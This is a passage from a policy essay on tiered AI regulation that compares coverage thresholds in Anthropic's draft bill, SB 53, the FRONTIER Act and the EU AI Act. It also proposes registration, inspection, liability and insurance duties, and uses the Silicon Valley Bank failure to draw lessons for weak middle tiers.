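An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, likewise said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). If Anthropic had dropped a condition it often cites in its own defense, Cimino would probably have explained why when he answered the draft's critics.

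However, the draft left out parts of the framework. The framework recommended that governments explore licensing outside evaluators and publish standards for them. The draft required no license and set no standards, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Cimino acknowledged that the draft omitted some of what the company eventually wanted. The second condition could have been dropped in the same way, though it is simpler to write into a bill than a licensing system is.

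Press reports don't settle the matter either. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, applies both conditions to the draft and counts five companies that would meet them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But it takes the conditions from the June framework, and its count may be low. Amazon easily has the money and would also qualify if it has trained a model above 10^25 operations. Hashim criticizes the draft in detail but doesn't discuss which developers it would cover.

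If the draft kept the second condition, Sacks was wrong to suggest that it would cover start-ups in general. His warning would still have some merit because he said "eventually", and a start-up can pass $500 million in revenue while its models remain far behind the leaders'. If the draft dropped the condition, he was right, and the bill would have been much broader than the framework Anthropic had publicly defended.

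### Three firms

Three hypothetical companies show how much these definitions matter. All three sell in the EU and earn all their revenue from AI.

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring start-up | 2 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | $200 million |
| Coding company | 4 × 10^25 operations | $800 million | $600 million |
| Research laboratory | 3 × 10^26 operations | $60 million | $3 billion |

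Each rule would cover a different set of them.

| Rule | Tutoring start-up | Coding company | Research laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's June framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Basic duties only |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Yes, in the middle tier |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Yes |
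| $1 billion entity-based trigger | No | No | Yes |

The tutoring start-up is the kind of company Sacks worried about. Suppose hiring evaluators, writing reports and protecting model weights costs $10 million a year. That would be a quarter of the start-up's revenue but only 1.25 percent of the coding company's. A line at 10^25 operations with no other condition could stop the start-up from training its own models, or lead it to keep them just below the line.

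The coding company is a harder case for Anthropic's framework, which would give it the same duties as OpenAI even though its model took a twenty-fifth of the computation that leading models take. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would exempt it. Raising Anthropic's line to 10^26 would too, but it would also exempt any rich company that had found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation. A right to rebut, as in the EU, would be more precise, because it would exempt only companies that could show their models are no threat, as the coding company could.

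A test based only on revenue can miss a major developer, such as the research laboratory. It has trained a model three times as large as California's threshold and spends $3 billion a year, but it would be exempt from SB 53's main duties because it has few customers and so too little revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it because a company can meet the second condition through either revenue or spending.

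Now suppose the tutoring start-up distilled its model from a much stronger one, and its model can explain how to make a dangerous virus. Its revenue, budget and training run are the same as before, so the framework, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the $1 billion trigger would still exempt it. The EU's rules would cover it, and the start-up would have trouble rebutting the presumption if its model matched the most advanced ones. If the start-up had used only 9 × 10^24 operations, even the EU would have to discover the danger and designate the model. An American law that exempts small developers because they can't afford to comply could give officials the same power to designate a dangerous model.

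## Can light duties for many be combined with heavy duties for a few?

A single law can use tiers to put light duties on thousands of organizations and heavy duties on a handful. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, but all of them apply to developers of very large models. A broader scheme would also cover the employers and lenders that Colorado regulates.

### Building the tiers

Legislators would first have to decide which duties are cheap enough to apply widely. A duty suits a broad tier if a firm can carry it out at a small fixed cost, using information it already has. Registration and a standard notice to job applicants both qualify. To register, an employer only has to give its name, the software it uses and what the software is for. Incident reports cost almost nothing until something goes wrong, and a regulator could use them to discover that the same product has failed at 50 firms,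 which no single firm would notice.

Testing for dangerous abilities, outside audits and strong protection for model weights need specialists, and usually only the developer can fix any problems found. These duties belong with frontier developers. A government power to block a release should also apply to them, since few models could justify it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let officials halt a dangerous model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

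A scheme built this way might look like this:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Anyone who uses AI | Only ordinary law, including liability for harm |
| Listed uses | Organizations that use AI to help decide who gets jobs, loans or homes | Register; give notice; explain and correct decisions; report serious incidents |
| Mid-level developers | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and spend over $100 million a year on AI | Run standard safety tests and publish the results; report incidents; maintain basic security |
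| Frontier developers | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI, and any others that officials designate because of a dangerous model | Outside tests and audits; isolated test environments; strong protection for weights; possible orders to halt a release |

The tiers also need different kinds of rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators start by giving frontier developers general principles, supervise them closely, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty this creates. A dental practice can't, so the duties for listed uses should be as specific as "give every applicant this form".

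A developer should move up a tier when it starts a large training run, because some of the duties apply during training. An employer would move up when it begins using AI for a listed decision. Officials could also move a developer up after a serious incident or a worrying test result, and the developer could appeal. Moving down should take longer, perhaps two years below the threshold, so that a company can't escape its duties by postponing one training run.

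### Smaller steps between tiers

Companies have less reason to stay small if duties increase in several small steps as they grow than if duties increase in one large step. Suppose a duty costs $20 million and starts at $500 million in revenue. A company just below that threshold with a 10 percent profit margin would reduce its profit by growing past it, unless it could pass $700 million.

Suppose the law instead adds the same $20 million in four steps of $5 million, at $500 million, $600 million, $700 million and $800 million. A company that grows to $690 million has crossed only two thresholds and keeps $59 million in profit. That is more than the $50 million it would make by stopping just short of the first threshold, so it has good reason to grow.

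Each step still creates a range, here $50 million wide, in which growth doesn't pay. Legislators can remove these ranges by making a duty increase gradually with company size. If testing and inspection cost a company 5 percent of its revenue above $500 million, up to the same $20 million, each extra $10 million of revenue brings in $1 million of profit and adds $500,000 to those costs. Inspection days can increase gradually, but some duties are all-or-nothing, such as isolating a test environment from the internet.

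### Registration as legal infrastructure

Registration can help governments direct inspections, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also describes it as a foundation for later rules, as registers of companies, cars and pesticides have been. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry with a threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about, but they would not have to meet any safety standard.

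This proposal would combine a moderate duty for a few developers with a very light one for many customers. Any business that bought a model or its services would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A developer that didn't register its model would therefore lose its business customers, even if it was based abroad. The government could also suspend a dangerous model's registration, and businesses would then have to stop using it.

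Software could probably do the checking automatically each time a business used a model. Hadfield thinks disclosure should not be a major burden for developers either, but gives no cost estimate. But suspending a model could be very disruptive. If 50,000 businesses relied on it, they would all lose it on the same day, so the power to suspend needs the same limits as an order to block a release.

A criminal who had downloaded a model would ignore the registry. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check open-weight models they run for their own purposes, and notes that such models were then much smaller than GPT-4. That is less reassuring now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

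### Supervising thousands of low-risk users

A regulator with a register of 20,000 employers and lenders still can't visit them all. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) is a study of how environmental agencies in the United Kingdom and Ireland dealt with the same problem at sites such as septic tanks and dry cleaners.

They warn that a regulator can't safely ignore low risks. Some sites are low-risk only because they have a good manager, who may leave. Small risks can also add up. One farm that washes a little waste into a river does hardly any damage, but thousands of farms can ruin it. A regulator that assesses each farm separately may never notice the combined damage. Similarly, hiring software might wrongly reject only ten people a year at one employer, but 50,000 if 5,000 employers use it.

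Black and Baldwin list 22 tools for such cases, many of which need few visits. An agency can inspect a sample of sites or check only one theme. It can test a river downstream instead of visiting every farm along it. An AI regulator could likewise test a hiring system by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

Agencies can also use inspections that others already carry out. The Environment Agency in England and Wales cut its visits to certain pig and poultry farms from twice a year to once every three years after it began using reports from companies that already inspected the farms annually for supermarkets. Officials told Black and Baldwin that this was working well, but the arrangement was new and they were judging their own scheme. An AI regulator could use reports from large employers that already check their software suppliers, though the Gujarat experiment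 shows the danger of letting firms choose and pay their own inspectors.

Campaigns can reach businesses that inspectors rarely visit. Britain's health and safety regulator, which inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years, developed different messages for different kinds of small business. But field staff at the environmental agencies thought that general information did little to improve compliance and that direct advice worked best. Several US states had better results when they asked small sites to certify their own compliance and then inspected some at random and others on suspicion. This may be the best model for AI notices, because the form reminds a firm of its duties and the inspections give it a reason to answer honestly.

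### Liability as a background duty

Liability law already places a kind of light duty on everyone. A clinic whose AI system recommends a dangerous dose may have to compensate the patient, whatever the clinic's size and whether or not any AI law covers it. Liability therefore covers harms that legislators did not think to list. The duty is light because the clinic has no forms to file and can choose its own precautions.

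Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $20 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It won't spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the danger, even though the safeguard would spare the public the $10 million in expected harm.

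Compulsory insurance can help. If the start-up had to carry $2 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $2 million a year for the risk, and the safeguard would pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective, which is hard to judge for new dangers. A severe pandemic might also cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. For disasters on that scale, the law has to require precautions in advance.

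Victims must also be able to find someone to sue. Hadfield expects this to become harder as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, sign contracts and buy goods. She proposes registering each agent to an identifiable person or company. If legislators let people sue agents directly, the agents would need assets or insurance of their own.

### Silicon Valley Bank

American banking shows how tiering can go wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet stricter standards. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, decide which standards to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 rule put large banks into four categories and gave the fourth the lightest duties.

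Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in the fourth category when it failed in March 2023 with more than $200 billion in assets. Most of its depositors were technology companies, and 94 percent of its deposits were not federally insured. When it announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities, depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve worked out what the old rules would have required of SVB. The bank would have faced its first official stress test in 2020 instead of 2024. It would also have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. SVB would have failed this second test every month from March 2022 to February 2023. In December 2022 it had about 91 percent of what the test required, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion.

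A weaker version of the liquidity test, set at 70 percent of the full requirement, would have applied to SVB from late 2023. SVB would have passed it in each of those months, so the weaker test would have given false reassurance. An AI law could avoid this mistake by giving mid-level developers fewer tests than frontier developers while keeping those tests just as strict.

SVB also grew faster than its regulatory requirements tightened. According to Americans for Financial Reform's *Current Crisis Stems from Mutually Reinforcing Changes to Law, Regulation and Supervision*, its assets grew 63 percent from 2019 to the end of 2020 and more than 83 percent in the following year, so they roughly tripled. Long transition periods then delayed the stricter requirements. AI developers can grow even faster, so they should have months, not years, to comply after entering a higher tier.

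### Did lighter rules cause the failure?

In its review, the Fed blamed SVB's managers and its own supervisors as well as the weaker rules. It accepted that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, according to Fortune (2023).

Others think the change in the rules hardly mattered. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a review by the consulting firm Starling. She said that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that the 2018 law did not cause their delay in acting (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake.

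An opinion article, American Banker's *Don't rush to undo the tailoring of bank liquidity requirements*, estimates that to survive the withdrawals, SVB would have needed twice the liquidity that the full test required. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when it relaxed the rules, puts most of the blame on SVB's executives. According to American Banker's *Quarles issues stark warnings to Fed in wake of bank failures*, he also points out that none of the supervisors' 31 findings at the bank focused on its two fatal weaknesses, its exposure to rising interest rates and its uninsured deposits.

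Bowman and Quarles both have an interest in this conclusion. In a February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators noted that Bowman had voted for the relaxation, and the Fed has not released Starling's full report. But the 2023 review wasn't independent either, since Fed staff wrote it, and they wrote it quickly.

The two explanations are compatible. The full liquidity test probably would not have stopped the run. But SVB would have started failing it in March 2022, by which time Bowman says supervisors should have known of the danger. Examiners who were afraid to act on their own judgment might have found it easier to act on a clear violation. SVB might also have changed its business to pass the test, or to avoid the category of banks that had to take it.

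For AI, this suggests that a middle tier should keep the measurements that give early warning, even if it drops more expensive duties. The law should also specify what inspectors must do when a developer fails a test, so that warnings lead to action.

### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the costs of a tiered AI law might add up.

| Tier | Firms | Yearly cost per firm | Total cost | Inspection days per firm | Total days |
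|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 20,000 | $500 | $10 million | 0.05 on average | 1,000 |
| Mid-level developers | 40 | $500,000 | $20 million | 20 | 800 |
| Frontier developers | 6 | $20 million | $120 million | 400 | 2,400 |
| All | 20,046 | | $150 million | | 4,200 |

If each inspector works 200 days a year, the regulator needs 21 inspectors. The six frontier developers bear 80 percent of the compliance costs and receive more than half of the inspection days.

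The 1,000 days for listed uses allow 1,000 short visits. The regulator might make 500 in response to complaints and incident reports, 300 on a single theme such as hiring by retailers, and 200 at random. If 30 of the 200 random visits find a violation, the regulator can estimate that about 15 percent of all 20,000 firms are breaking the rules, with a likely range of 10 to 20 percent. It can then see whether compliance improves from year to year while visiting very few firms.

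Leaving aside the inspectors' pay, the duties for listed uses are worth their cost if they prevent an average of $500 of harm a year at each firm, perhaps by correcting one mistaken refusal. The duties for developers cost $140 million. If the main danger is a $10 billion disaster, they need to reduce its yearly probability by 1.4 percentage points to be worth their cost. It is much harder to judge whether they would.

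Small changes to the broad tier have large effects because it covers 20,000 firms. A yearly impact assessment costing each firm $5,000 would add $100 million, almost as much as the total cost of the duties on frontier developers. Visiting every firm once a year would take 100 inspectors instead of five.

### Would the light duties stay light?

Critics of broad regulation worry that light duties will grow. Suppose legislators add a $500 duty to the broad tier every two years. No single addition seems worth fighting, but after ten years the cost to each firm has risen from $500 to $3,000, and the total for all firms from $10 million to $60 million.

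Regulators can have their own reasons to expand a tier. Black and Baldwin found that environmental agencies charged higher fees to firms in higher risk categories, which gave the agencies a reason to keep firms there. Departments within an agency may also exaggerate the risks they oversee to win more staff. An AI regulator's budget therefore shouldn't depend on how many firms it places in each tier.

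So far, regulatory duties haven't always grown. Colorado replaced heavy duties with lighter ones, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Congress relaxed the rules for banks like SVB. Still, a legislature could limit the risk of growth by capping the hours of paperwork it requires from firms in the broad tier. Once it reached the cap, it would have to remove an old duty before adding a new one. It could also make duties expire unless it renewed them. ARI's whole blueprint would expire after nine years.

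ARI would also prevent regulators from ever lowering the safety standards for frontier developers. That makes some sense for catastrophic risks, where companies might otherwise press for weaker standards each year. A similar rule for small employers would make the critics' prediction more likely to come true, because legislators could add duties but never remove one that had proved useless.

### Could a narrow federal law remove broad state protections?

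Tiering also has a political risk in the United States. Supporters of heavy duties on frontier developers might try to win votes in Congress by agreeing to preempt state laws that protect people from unfair decisions. In the illustration, removing the duties for listed uses would save businesses $10 million a year, but 20,000 organizations could then stop giving notices and explanations. Stronger frontier duties wouldn't make up for that loss because they prevent different harms. A frontier audit, for example, wouldn't help a rejected applicant correct a false record.

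Congress can avoid this by preempting only state laws that put the same kind of duty on the same companies. The FRONTIER Act comes close, since it would displace state frontier laws but preserve state rules on the use of AI. Courts would still have to settle some difficult cases, such as whether a state rule requiring the makers of hiring software to test it for bias regulates development or use.

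ARI's blueprint would leave states more power. A developer that complied with federal law would automatically satisfy any state requirement that was equivalent or weaker, but states could still set stricter ones. Companies could therefore still face different rules in different states, so they would get less in return for accepting heavy duties, which may make such a law harder to pass.

If Congress preempts state laws, the preemption should end when the federal duties do. Otherwise, frontier developers' federal duties could expire while states are still barred from imposing duties of their own.
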